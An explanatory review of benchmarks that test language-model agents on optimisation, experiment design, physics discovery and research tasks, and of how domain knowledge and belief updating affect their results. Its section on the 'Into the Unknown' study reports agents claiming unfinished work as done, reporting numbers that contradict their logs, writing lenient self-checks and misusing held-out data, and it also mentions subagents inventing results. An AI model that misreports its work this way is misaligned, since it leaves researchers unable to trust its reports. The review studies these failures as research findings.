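Newer models can handle molecules better, at least when they write the molecules themselves. Hu and colleagues gave Opus 5 a budget of 210 evaluations on 23 molecular goals, such as recreating a known drug or combining several desirable properties. Its ten best molecules scored 0.596 on average, level with 0.590 for GenMol, a specialised program trained on a large collection of drug-like molecules. GenMol still had the best trajectory score on 13 of the 23 goals, reflecting a faster start that the final scores alone don't show. ExLLM, a system that adds search machinery around a language model, reached 0.738. On four goals that Hu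 and colleagues examined closely, most of the other classical and specialised methods needed at least three times as many evaluations to match Opus 5.

### Continuous and combinatorial problems

The form of the feedback can matter as much as the subject. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 machine-learning tasks with 10 combinatorial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Each model worked on every task in two ways, once with a record of its earlier attempts and their results and once, to control for repetition, with the same number of independent attempts.

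In the most extreme case, GPT-4o did better with the record after 20 steps on 18 of the 20 machine-learning tasks but on only four of the ten combinatorial ones. Across the ten models that Li and colleagues group as proprietary, the version with the record won 138 of 200 comparisons (69%) on machine-learning tasks and 56 of 100 on combinatorial ones. Feedback therefore clearly helped with machine learning but helped little, if at all, with combinatorial problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

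Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the information the agent gets from the results. If a lower learning rate raises accuracy from 0.81 to 0.83, an even lower one is worth trying. If a checker reports that a route visits one city twice, the report identifies the error but doesn't indicate which new route would be short. A person would usually repair the faulty part and keep the rest, but the models often wrote a whole new route and lost whatever was good about the old one.

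The strongest reasoning models also had less to gain. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave no invalid answers to the combinatorial problems, and within five steps it had closed 76% of the gap between the starting solution and an expert method. By step 20 it had closed 79% with the record and 76% without it.

Li and colleagues call the machine-learning tasks continuous, but the agent works on them by editing a whole program. It can change the type of model or how the program prepares the data, as well as adjust numbers. Knowledge of machine learning helps with all of these edits, so the 69% doesn't measure numerical search alone. In the combinatorial tasks, the agent had to write out each answer directly and couldn't write code to search for it, as a programmer normally would.

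The starting program can also change the outcome. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) compares two starting layouts, several small functions and one large function, on two public data-science competitions. When the task was to predict which passengers vanished from a fictional spaceship, the best run with small functions beat 87% of human entries, compared with 73% for the best run with one large function. When the task was to predict house prices, the large function did better, beating 76% of human entries compared with 55%. Average accuracy on the spaceship task was almost identical for the two layouts, so the difference there, which comes from the best of five runs, could easily be chance.

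## Separating domain knowledge from skill at search

Language models did better relative to Bayesian optimisation on reactions with named ingredients than on functions without names. Because these were different problems, the comparison doesn't show how much the names contributed. Redko and colleagues point out that a model's prior knowledge is hard to observe directly, and that in a complete agent its effect mixes with the effects of the feedback, the budget and the surrounding software.

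One solution is for the evaluator to keep the candidates and their measured values the same while removing the names, then the descriptions and finally the subject itself. LEAPBench did a simple version of this by hiding parameter names. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of each prompt and tracked the models' beliefs after every round.

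### One table of results, three prompts

Akke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven sets of recorded data. These cover two chemical reactions, two proteins, short peptides that clump together, materials for organic solar cells and mixed-metal catalysts. The smallest set has 301 candidates and the largest about 159,000. Each run lasted ten rounds, with a budget of 30 to 100 experiments.

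In one of the reactions, the model chooses a base, a ligand, a solvent, a temperature and a concentration from 1,728 combinations. The prompts present this task as follows:

| Prompt | Task | An entry in the list of options |
|---|---|---|
| Full names | Improve a palladium-catalysed direct arylation of an imidazole | X-Phos: very bulky, electron-rich |
| Generic names | Improve a palladium-catalysed cross-coupling | ligand1: very bulky, electron-rich |
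| Bare categories | Maximise an unknown function | Coupe, in a list of vehicles |

If a model does worse with generic names than with full names, it was probably using knowledge of particular compounds. If it does even worse with bare categories, it was also using general chemistry, such as the effect of a bulky ligand. Bare categories give it little information beyond the measured values.

The separation isn't perfect. The bare version still lists the temperatures as 90, 105 and 120, under the heading "span". In the protein and peptide tasks, the generic version keeps the real amino acids, because a model could easily identify them from any description.

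The method can also expose memorised answers. Akke and colleagues originally included an eighth dataset of 192 perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells. With full names, all the models consistently put one of the three best candidates in their first batch, before seeing any results. A random batch of three would do so less than 5% of the time. The behaviour disappeared with generic names, although the chemical descriptions were the same. Akke and colleagues dropped the dataset from the main results.

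### What domain knowledge was worth

On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1, the 95% interval for the reasoning models' average score was 0.66 to 0.82 with full names and 0.63 to 0.77 with bare categories. Akke and colleagues estimate that domain knowledge saved about one batch of experiments. The interval runs from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, so knowledge could have slowed the models by a fraction of a batch or saved them a quarter of the run. It is wide because results differed greatly across the seven datasets. The models beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell materials and the peptides but did worse than it on the others.

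No combination of prompt and set-up decisively beat even the average of four statistical methods, which is an easier target than the best of the four. The models often scored similarly with full and generic names, which suggests that they relied more on the chemical descriptions than on recall of particular compounds.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) found that restoring the identities of the task and its parameters raised the average score on six real-world tasks from 0.465 to 0.595, but more detailed domain knowledge did not automatically help further.

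In some benchmarks, the task name reveals the answer. One task in PMO, a set of molecular design problems, is to recreate the drug celecoxib. Agents typically see the task name "celecoxib_rediscovery" in every prompt, and may also receive celecoxib's structure as a reference compound. *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* (2026) removes the name and the reference compounds, separately and together, and attributes most of the apparent gain to these leaks. Its tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

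Removing written advice can also make almost no difference. In *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had 50 simulations to design an energy system. It needed a median of 18 simulations to come within 1% of the lowest known cost when it had a file of domain knowledge, and 19.5 when it didn't. The simulator prints the investment and running costs after every run, so the model could work out most of the file's contents. It also still knew that it was designing an energy system, so this test removed much less information than a bare prompt does.

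An evaluator can also remove one fact at a time. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) deletes each of five statements about a battery design problem in turn and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. This shows which statements the search depends on.

### Where knowledge misled the models

In Akke and colleagues' tests, full names did the clearest harm in the choice of ligand for the direct arylation. The best ligand is CgMe-PPh, which has 13 results on Google Scholar, compared with 2,600 for X-Phos, the best-known strong ligand for this general class of reactions. With bare categories, GPT-5.4 used CgMe-PPh in 48.5% of its experiments. With full names, it used CgMe-PPh in only 5.6%, less than the 8.3% expected from choosing among the 12 ligands at random, and used X-Phos in 63.3%.

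GPT-5.4's reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, mentioned CgMe-PPh in only 22.7% of rounds. Some traces described it as a possible "high-value exploration target", but the model then usually chose something else. Qwen3.5 showed a weaker form of the same bias, and the other three models showed no significant sign of it.

A smaller bias appeared with TrpB, part of an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. When the prompt named the enzyme, the models used tryptophan in 6.5% of the positions they filled in the first round, compared with 4.8% when it didn't. Tryptophan is very rare among the best variants. The difference was no longer significant over the whole run, so the results seem to have partly corrected this bias. GPT-5.4 seldom tested CgMe-PPh, so it got fewer results that could correct its view of it.

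The models also tended to start with simple options. On the catalyst task they chose two-metal mixtures about 18–25% of the time, compared with 6% for random choice, although the best catalysts were mostly mixtures of four metals. That range covers all three prompts, so the tendency probably reflects a general habit more than knowledge of catalysts. Akke and colleagues note that starting simply would probably be good advice for a person too.

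### How a rational agent changes its beliefs

The average benefit from knowledge could be small because the models stick to prior knowledge and neglect the results, which researchers call entrenchment, or because they overreact to the first results and abandon useful knowledge. To find out which, Akke and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read each reasoning trace and estimate the probability the model assigned to each option being part of the best candidate. They also inferred each model's beliefs from the options it chose. The two measures had a correlation of 0.76.

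They compared the changes in these beliefs with those of a rational agent that updates by the rules of probability. Such an agent may know that its next result will probably make it more confident, but the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal its current belief. If that average were higher than its current confidence in a ligand, it would already have a reason to be more confident.

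Suppose an agent gives ligand A an 80% chance of being the better of two ligands. A test of A has a 90% chance of a good result if A is better and a 40% chance if it isn't.

- A good result has probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The agent's belief then rises to 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9.
- A bad result has probability 0.20. The belief then falls to 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

The average belief after the test is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the same as before, because the likely small rise balances the unlikely large fall.

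Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test. They showed that a rational agent's beliefs move, on average, by exactly as much as its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If p is the belief in A, with 1 − p for the other ligand B, then

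movement = 2 × (change in p)²

uncertainty = 2 × p × (1 − p)

In the example, movement is 0.02 after a good result and 0.32 after a bad one, which averages 0.08 when weighted by the probability of each result. Uncertainty also falls by an average of 0.08, from 0.32 to 0.24. Excess movement is the average movement minus the average fall in uncertainty, so here it is zero.

The Martingale score, which He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, introduced, tests whether the average change depends on the belief before it. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes in belief, plotted against the beliefs before the change. A positive slope means that strong beliefs tend to get stronger, and a negative slope means that they tend to weaken. The table compares the rational agent with two others that respond differently to a bad result:

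| Agent | Belief after a good result | Belief after a bad result | Average belief | Excess movement | Martingale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Overreacting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | +0.072 | −0.2 |
| Entrenched | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | −0.072 | +0.2 |

On average, the overreacting agent's belief in A falls from 0.80 to 0.74, and its belief in B rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The slope of the change in belief against the starting belief is therefore (−0.06 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.2.

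A score of zero doesn't prove that an agent is rational, because an agent that ignores every result never changes its beliefs and so scores zero on both tests. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) adds that excess movement is also zero for any updating rule when the starting belief is 50%.

### Evidence of overreaction

Errors in reading a model's beliefs can make a rational agent seem to overreact. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.80, but the judge reads it as 0.85 in one round and 0.80 in the next. The unchanged belief appears to fall after a high reading, which pulls the Martingale score below zero.

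Akke and colleagues therefore use the reading from one round earlier. If bₜ is the judge's reading in round t and cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, then

corrected score = cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The change from bₜ to bₜ₊₁ doesn't involve bₜ₋₁, so an error in bₜ₋₁ can't create a false connection. For excess movement, a reading that is too high by chance produces a rise and then a matching fall, and the size of this zigzag determines how much movement to subtract. In a test of both corrections on an artificial rational agent with noisy readings, the Martingale score was −0.035 before correction and 0.002 after, indistinguishable from zero.

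After correction, the models still overreacted with all three prompts and on all six datasets where Akke and colleagues could measure beliefs. The first update was about three times as large as later ones, which suggests that early results replaced much of what the models initially believed.

The correction only deals with random errors, but the judge may also exaggerate consistently. The recorded beliefs were clearly overconfident when compared with the full data, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the judge caused this. If a judge read 0.8 as 0.9 and 0.4 as 0.3, a rational agent would appear to overreact. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices gave the same finding, but they could have a similar bias, because an agent that is only 60% sure of a ligand may reasonably use it in every experiment.

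A study by He and colleagues had found entrenchment instead. It covered forecasting questions, debates about opinions and reviews of research papers, and the Martingale score was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning. The study didn't correct for noise, but noise would have lowered the scores, so it can't explain the result. The two studies probably differ because of the type of task. He and colleagues looked at how beliefs change as a model reasons, while Akke and colleagues gave their models new measurements every round. The strength of the evidence may also matter. In experiments, people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and a few measurements among thousands of candidates are weak evidence.

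### Models that intend to explore but stay close to known results

Akke and colleagues found that the models discussed exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. For 94% of the exploratory ideas, the next batch included at least one of the options mentioned. But the candidates as a whole were rarely very new.

One measure of an experiment's novelty is the share of its settings that differ from those of the closest earlier experiment. If a recipe has five settings and only the ligand has changed, its novelty is 1/5. A model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with novelty or with its use of rarely tried options, and it correlated only weakly with the number of options the model tried for the first time. A model might, for example, put a new ligand into an otherwise familiar recipe and describe that as exploration.

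Of the statistical methods, only directed evolution stayed closer to earlier experiments, because it randomly changes one setting of the best candidate so far. Switching on reasoning made the models stay even closer. Akke and colleagues call this tendency context-stickiness, because the models choose candidates similar to those listed in their prompts.

They also fitted a formula to the choices, using a Gaussian process to estimate each candidate's value and uncertainty:

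probability of choosing x ∝ exp(V × mean(x) + U × sd(x))

V measures how strongly an agent prefers high predicted values, and U measures how strongly it prefers uncertain candidates. GP-UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, but the reasoning models had a U of about −3, so they avoided uncertain candidates. U was similar with full names and with bare categories, which suggests that domain knowledge doesn't cause this avoidance.

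Akke and colleagues think this may explain why shuffled results made no difference in Gupta and colleagues' gene experiments. Shuffling leaves the same genes in the prompt, so a context-sticky model may choose similar ones either way. The finding would still hold, since a model that chooses the same genes whatever the results isn't learning from them.

### What a statistical tool and a missing history repair

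Telling the models to explore had little effect. Akke and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking the models to consider every candidate and to reduce uncertainty for later rounds. The models avoided uncertain candidates slightly less, but none of the three measures of exploration changed significantly. The researchers tried only one wording.

A tool helped more by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and ranking the untested candidates by predicted value, by predicted value plus a bonus for uncertainty, or by expected improvement. With the tool, the language models moved about halfway towards the statistical methods that take uncertainty into account. Their intention to explore also began to match what they did, but their scores did not reliably improve.

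Akke and colleagues then removed the table of past experiments from the prompt, so the models could learn from the results only through the tool. They also disabled filtering candidates by ingredient, because models without a history kept applying the same filters. After these changes, the models accepted about as much uncertainty as Thompson sampling, a method that draws a plausible function from the statistical model and picks that function's best point. When each change was tested separately, removing the history accounted for most of the effect.

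This supports the idea that the list of past results causes the stickiness. Some of the change may be mechanical, though, because a model that can't see any results has little to follow except the tool's rankings. Greater exploration also didn't clearly improve scores. In the comparison with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, scores changed by between −0.06 and +0.02 with full names and between −0.02 and +0.05 with bare categories. Local search may work well on some of these datasets.

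### PhysGym: removing the physics step by step

Knowledge can make a larger difference when the aim is to find a law. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, turned 97 physics problems into simulated experiments. An agent sets the inputs, such as a mass and a charge, sees the output and must find the equation that connects them. It has a budget of 100 experiments and may check one proposed formula along the way. The table shows the percentage of problems solved as the agent receives less information:

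| What the agent sees | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description, meanings of variables, usual symbols | 66 | 63 | 23 |
| Meanings of variables, usual symbols | 49 | 41 | 21 |
| Usual symbols only | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Only var_1, var_2 and so on | 31 | 28 | 12 |

With the full description, an agent can in theory derive the equation without running an experiment, so the top row is close to a static test. In the bottom row, the agent has to rely almost entirely on experiments. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to work out equations. They did best when the prompt explained what each symbol meant, and much worse when the variables were called A, B and C.

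Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Flash, clearly beat it when both were told what the variables meant, but the two did about equally well without that information. Pro therefore seems to have been better at using physics, but little or no better at inferring equations from data. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) uses invented physical laws to make recall less useful.

Knowledge mattered most in problems with many variables. Flash and o4-mini solved problems with ten or more variables only when they had the full description. One reason is that knowledge helps an agent choose which values to test. In one problem, light hits a moving mirror and changes the mirror's speed. The change depends on the ratio of the light's energy to mc², where m is the mirror's mass and c is the speed of light, so it is too small to notice at ordinary values. Without the full description, Gemini used too little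 energy, saw the speed stay the same and kept returning to the idea that it never changes. No model solved this problem without the full description.

Chen and colleagues also report problems that models solved only when given less information. In one, a charged ball moves inside a rotating tube, and Flash and o4-mini found the equation only when they weren't told what the variables meant. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to experiments that covered a narrow range, because models that recognised the physics chose realistic values, such as charges of a millionth of a coulomb.

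The scoring may be partly responsible. The true equation is 4√(13/23) × √(kqQ/mL³), and 4√(13/23) is about 3.0072. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the meanings of the variables, submitted 3.0072 × √(|kqQ|/mL³). For the positive charges in the problem, this is correct to five significant figures, but PhysGym counted it as a failure because it requires an equivalent equation.

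## Long optimisation runs with code

In LEAPBench, a language model proposes every trial itself and gets at most 30 of them. An agent that can write and run programs can instead leave the numerical search to a classical optimiser. For example, an agent asked to improve a program that predicts the melting points of alloys can run the program, check its prediction error, swap in a different statistical model and then start an automatic search over 500 combinations of settings. It can continue like this for hours, and its own skill at guessing numbers matters much less than in LEAPBench.

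*Agentic Optimization* (2026) tests agents that choose, configure and run classical optimisers on engineering design problems. Most problems allow 5,000 evaluations per run, and on one of them four agents started between 10 and 35 separate searches each. On one problem, several agents did worse than the best classical method but better than the other classical methods. On another, they did about as well as the best method, and 9 of their 40 runs beat the best run of any classical method. An engineer with a new problem doesn't know beforehand which method will work best, so even an agent that only comes close to the best one is useful.

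### REE: improving a working program

*REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) contains 100 open-ended problems from active research, covering 23 domains in five broad areas of science. Experts in the field reviewed each problem. The agent starts with a working program and has up to 12 hours to improve it. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), the agent may edit or replace the code and test its changes on development data, but the final score is based on separate, hidden test cases.

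Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Each agent tried each problem only once, so the difference between the top two could easily be due to chance, but the 19-problem gap between Claude and GLM-5.3 probably isn't.

The expert solution is an established method for the problem, and Xuan evaluated it under conditions comparable to the agent's. The 86% figure therefore compares the agent's program with an existing method, not with what a human expert would have produced from the same starter program in 12 hours. Someone who adapted the expert solution to the same data would probably have improved it too.

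The problems have different measures of success, such as accuracy or running time, so REE converts the results to a common scale with the expert solution as the reference point. Benchmarks do this in different ways. One method divides the agent's score by the expert's. Another puts the starter program at 0 and the expert solution at 1:

score = (agent − starter) / (expert − starter)

If the starter program is 70% accurate and the expert solution 75%, the two methods give these scores:

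| Agent's accuracy | Agent divided by expert | Starter at 0, expert at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (no improvement) | 0.93 | 0 |
| 74% | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 77% | 1.03 | 1.4 |

An agent scores above 1 on either scale exactly when it beats the expert, so the choice of scale wouldn't change a count of wins like the 86%. It does affect any statement about margins. Claude won by more than five points on 72 problems, and the size of the improvement that five points represents depends on the formula.

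The second scale can produce extreme scores when the expert solution is barely better than the starter. If the expert solution reached only 70.1%, the agent with 77% would score 70 and dominate the average. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) describes a task from SWE-fficiency, a set of tasks on speeding up software, in which the expert's version runs only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a cap, that task would make up a third of the total score.

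*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, cuts scores off at 0 and 1. This prevents the problem but hides how far an agent goes beyond the reference. The top score also stands for an exact answer in some tasks (such as solving every chess puzzle), an estimated engineering limit in others, and a target that the task authors picked in two, so an average of the scores doesn't measure performance relative to people.

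Xuan also found that Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol overtook the expert solutions within the first two hours on average, and that their best programs mostly adapted or combined established methods from the field.

### ResearchGym and the change during 2026

Results from the start of the year were much worse. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five prominent AI papers from 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code, but kept the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the older ones, using one graphics chip for 12 to 24 hours. When the researchers put the removed methods back, they got nearly the published scores, so the tasks were solvable in that set-up.

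An agent running on GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times. It beat the older methods in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. On average, it completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, which are mostly different datasets and settings for testing a method. The successful run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, also beat the original researchers' method. Anyone who saw only that run would have thought the agent could outdo published researchers.

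Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could be below 1% or as high as about 30%. The failed runs went wrong because the agent gave up on ideas early, managed its time badly, relied on weak hypotheses and had trouble keeping track of parallel experiments. Its results stopped improving after about nine hours. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

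FrontierCS 2, which researchers at Berkeley released in December 2026, has a similar design and is much larger. They deleted the code for the main contribution of each of 48 computer science papers and gave agents five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the deleted code on 28 tasks, two Gemini 4 models on 26 each and GPT-6 Astra on 22. Claude's 58% success rate is far above the one run in 15 on ResearchGym, though the tasks differ, so the comparison isn't an exact measure of progress. It is also well below Claude's 86% on REE. The shorter time limit may explain some of that gap, and the deleted code was new research when it was published, whereas REE's expert solutions are established methods.

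*Singularity-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to building AI systems. In pre-training, where a language model learns to predict text, Opus 5.5 reached a perplexity of 12.77 on unseen text, compared with 14.17 for the human-built baseline (lower is better). In mid-training, a later stage, it scored 0.319, compared with 0.175 for the baseline. No agent beat the human-built baseline in post-training, the final stage, but the differences between the best three agents and the baseline were not statistically significant.

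The evaluation nonprofit METR compares models with people who attempt the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

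### Into the Unknown: writing a sound paper

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a scientific paper instead of a better program. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm tolerates before its output becomes wrong. Another is to map where a standard theory of plasmas stops predicting the results of detailed simulations.

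The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, internet access and a full list of the conditions its own paper must meet. It has no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted it up to five times so that it could review and improve its work. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then judged each submission on three sets of conditions:

- Integrity covers whether the work is honest and checkable. For example, every number in the paper must trace back to a log of the run that produced it.
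- Completeness covers the required files and records, such as a plan with a time stamp from before the evaluation runs.
- Sufficiency covers what the scientist said a successful follow-up would have to establish.

Nine agents produced 135 submissions, and none met every condition. The first two columns of the table each show how many submissions fully met one kind of condition, and the last shows how many met at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions.

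| Agent (15 papers each) | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency, at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The other five agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The integrity check failed 114 submissions. In 90 of them the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work that it hadn't done. Many submissions had several of these faults.

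Some failures involved no deliberate deception. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch program included only one size. The agent then wrote a completion check based on the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that all 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments. The agent kept trusting the check in later reviews.

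In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol's method lost to the baseline on the full dataset, missed an efficiency target and did worse on all three new materials. The model wrote the paper anyway and reported these limitations. This was honest, but the scientist had asked for a method that worked. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found checks that were too lenient in 58. In 34, the agent identified a requirement it had missed, but documented the shortfall or continued with a worse solution instead of fixing it.

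Lack of time did not seem to be the obstacle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours per paper and met 52% of the completeness and sufficiency conditions, while GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 2.9 hours and met 75%. Lee and colleagues also found no link between running time and quality across different papers by the same agent. *Scientist World* (2026), which has agents either improve existing research results or develop new approaches, also found that computing hours and the number of steps explained almost none of the variation in scores. Neither study assigned running times at random, and an agent may run longer because it is stuck, so extra time could still help some runs.

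The ranking should be read with some caution because GPT-6 Astra, which came first, graded its own submissions, and a model may score work that resembles its own too highly. This bias would inflate Astra's results, so it can't explain why Astra had no fully successful paper.

Having a separate agent check the work may prevent some of the integrity failures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which a lead agent was told to double-check the work of its subagents. The subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the lead agent caught every case before the final draft. The agents also dropped attractive early claims when the evidence went against them. Two projects are too few to show how often such checking works.

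### A number to improve and a claim to establish

Claude Opus 5.5 took part in both REE and Into the Unknown, with 86 wins out of 100 in one and no valid paper out of 15 in the other. Much of the difference comes from what counts as success. An optimisation run needs only one good program, and the agent can discard the rest. If it made 60 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of beating the expert solution, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. A paper under strict grading has to meet every condition, so with 60 independent conditions and a 95% chance of meeting each, the agent would succeed only about 5% of the time. Strict grading alone doesn't explain the result, though, since even GPT-6 Astra met 90% of the success conditions on only four papers.

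The agent also gets better feedback in an optimisation run. After each change, it can use the score on the development data to decide whether to keep the change, even if it doesn't know why the change worked. No such score measures whether an experiment supports a conclusion, so the agent has to check that itself, and its checks were usually too lenient.

Keeping the best of many attempts can help an agent, but it can also produce a misleading result. Suppose an agent tries 60 versions of a method that are all equally good. Chance will make some of them look better on the development data, and the agent will pick one of those. REE's hidden test cases remove this false advantage before the final score. In a paper, the agent would have to disclose the other 59 versions or test the chosen one on fresh data. A related rule forbids using held-out data during development, and 23 of the 135 submissions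 broke it.

About half of the research directions in Into the Unknown ask for a measurable improvement, such as reconstructing a function from fewer measurements. The agents produced no valid papers on these directions. The judge found that 83 submissions missed the scientist's targets. The other 52 failed for other reasons, such as missing records or a poor explanation.

### What a win over a baseline shows about understanding

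Beating an expert solution in materials science or biology takes some domain knowledge. The agent has to know which methods exist, which ones suit the data and how to combine them. Two of the agents managed this in all five areas of REE. In Guo and colleagues' engineering tasks, missing domain knowledge was one of the most common reasons for failure.

An agent can still reduce its error without learning what causes the results. In the alloy example, one agent could halve the error by averaging five standard statistical models and tuning their settings, and learn nothing about why some alloys melt at higher temperatures. Another could reach the same error by finding that the program left out an important property of the metals. Both would beat the expert solution by the same margin, and they would score alike on the hidden test cases if those came from the same kind of data. But the second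 agent's program would be more likely to work on a new family of alloys.

Xuan's finding that the best programs mostly adapted or combined known methods fits either account, because a good scientist does that too. Removing the names from the data, as Akke and colleagues did with chemical reactions, would show how much the agent relied on knowledge of the subject. An evaluator could also ask the agent to predict, before each run, which change will help and by how much. An agent that tries things until the score rises would often be wrong, even if its final program was excellent. EurekaBench, another test of agents, deals with the gap between predicting accurately and explaining.

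## Accurate predictions without explanations

In the early 1600s Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by the same force that makes objects fall on Earth. Both accounts predict where Mars will be next month. Only Newton's lets us calculate how a comet's path bends near Jupiter, because Kepler's doesn't include Jupiter's gravity. Knowing the mechanism can allow correct predictions under new conditions, where a formula that fits past observations may fail.

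*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a similar gap in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer learned from the positions of planets in many solar systems and could predict long orbits accurately. After it was trained further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces part of the problem to the number of past positions the transformer is given. It learned a Keplerian model from a long record but a Newtonian one when limited to the last two positions. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity, which is required to predict its next position using Newton's laws.

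### Why a good fit can hide the cause

Sometimes the data aren't enough to identify the mechanism. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in which an agent must infer 15 properties of a river catchment from its weather and streamflow. One property controls how fast water leaves an upper store when the store overflows. If the store never overflowed during the record, every value of that property produces the same streamflow. GPT-6 Astra noted in its submission that a model could predict future flow very well while several properties stayed uncertain. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) makes the general point that real datasets are rarely enough to identify a unique, fully specified mechanism.

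In other cases the agent could learn the mechanism but doesn't need it to succeed. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WhatWorkedBench*, measured every combination of a few optional steps in 36 small computing tasks. One task is to search a set of scientific documents. These are the search-quality scores, where 1 is perfect:

| How the program counts words | Damping off | Damping on |
|---|---|---|
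| Every occurrence of a word | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Each word once per document | 0.544 | 0.544 |

Counting each word once improves the search when damping is off and makes it worse when damping is on. Damping reduces the weight of repeated words, so it has no effect once each word counts only once. An agent could find the best combination, which scores 0.629, without understanding how the two settings interact.

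In the tasks with four options, and therefore 16 combinations, a simple statistical method measured ten combinations and predicted the rest. It picked the best combination in 15 of 22 cases, but in 13 of those 15 it misjudged the effect of at least one option by more than 10% of the range of scores. That standard is strict, because each case has 32 effects to get right. Picking the best combination was also fairly easy, because the method had already measured most of them.

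Evaluators can test whether an agent has found the mechanism in several ways. NewtonBench mainly checks whether the agent's equation is equivalent to the true one. Murphy scores the agent's forecasts of what will happen under interventions it hasn't tried. A formula that only fits the earlier data should fail this test, but only if the new interventions differ enough from the old ones. Evaluators can also have a judge score the agent's explanation against a list of points that a good one should cover, separately from its predictions.

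### EurekaBench: prediction and insight on the same problem

EurekaBench, which came out in October 2026, uses separate scores for research problems that scientists have only partly solved. Geng and colleagues worked with ten specialists to write 26 problems: ten in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry. Each begins with a puzzling observation. In one, the agent has to find out why two models of heat and particle transport in a planned fusion reactor agree on how well the plasma holds its energy but differ by a factor of two in their predictions of fusion power.

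The agent investigates with the kind of simulator that researchers in the field use. Six of the neuroscience problems use a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, in which the agent can inject current into neurons or cut the connections between them. The agent has one GPU, four hours and up to 1,000 iterations. It then submits a written description of the mechanism, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of its experiments.

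Each submission receives three scores:

- Scientific constraints are basic assumptions of the field, such as accepted facts about the worm. The mechanism must not contradict any of them.
- Predictive accuracy measures how well the program predicts data that the agent hasn't seen. Each prediction test gives a score from 0 to 1.
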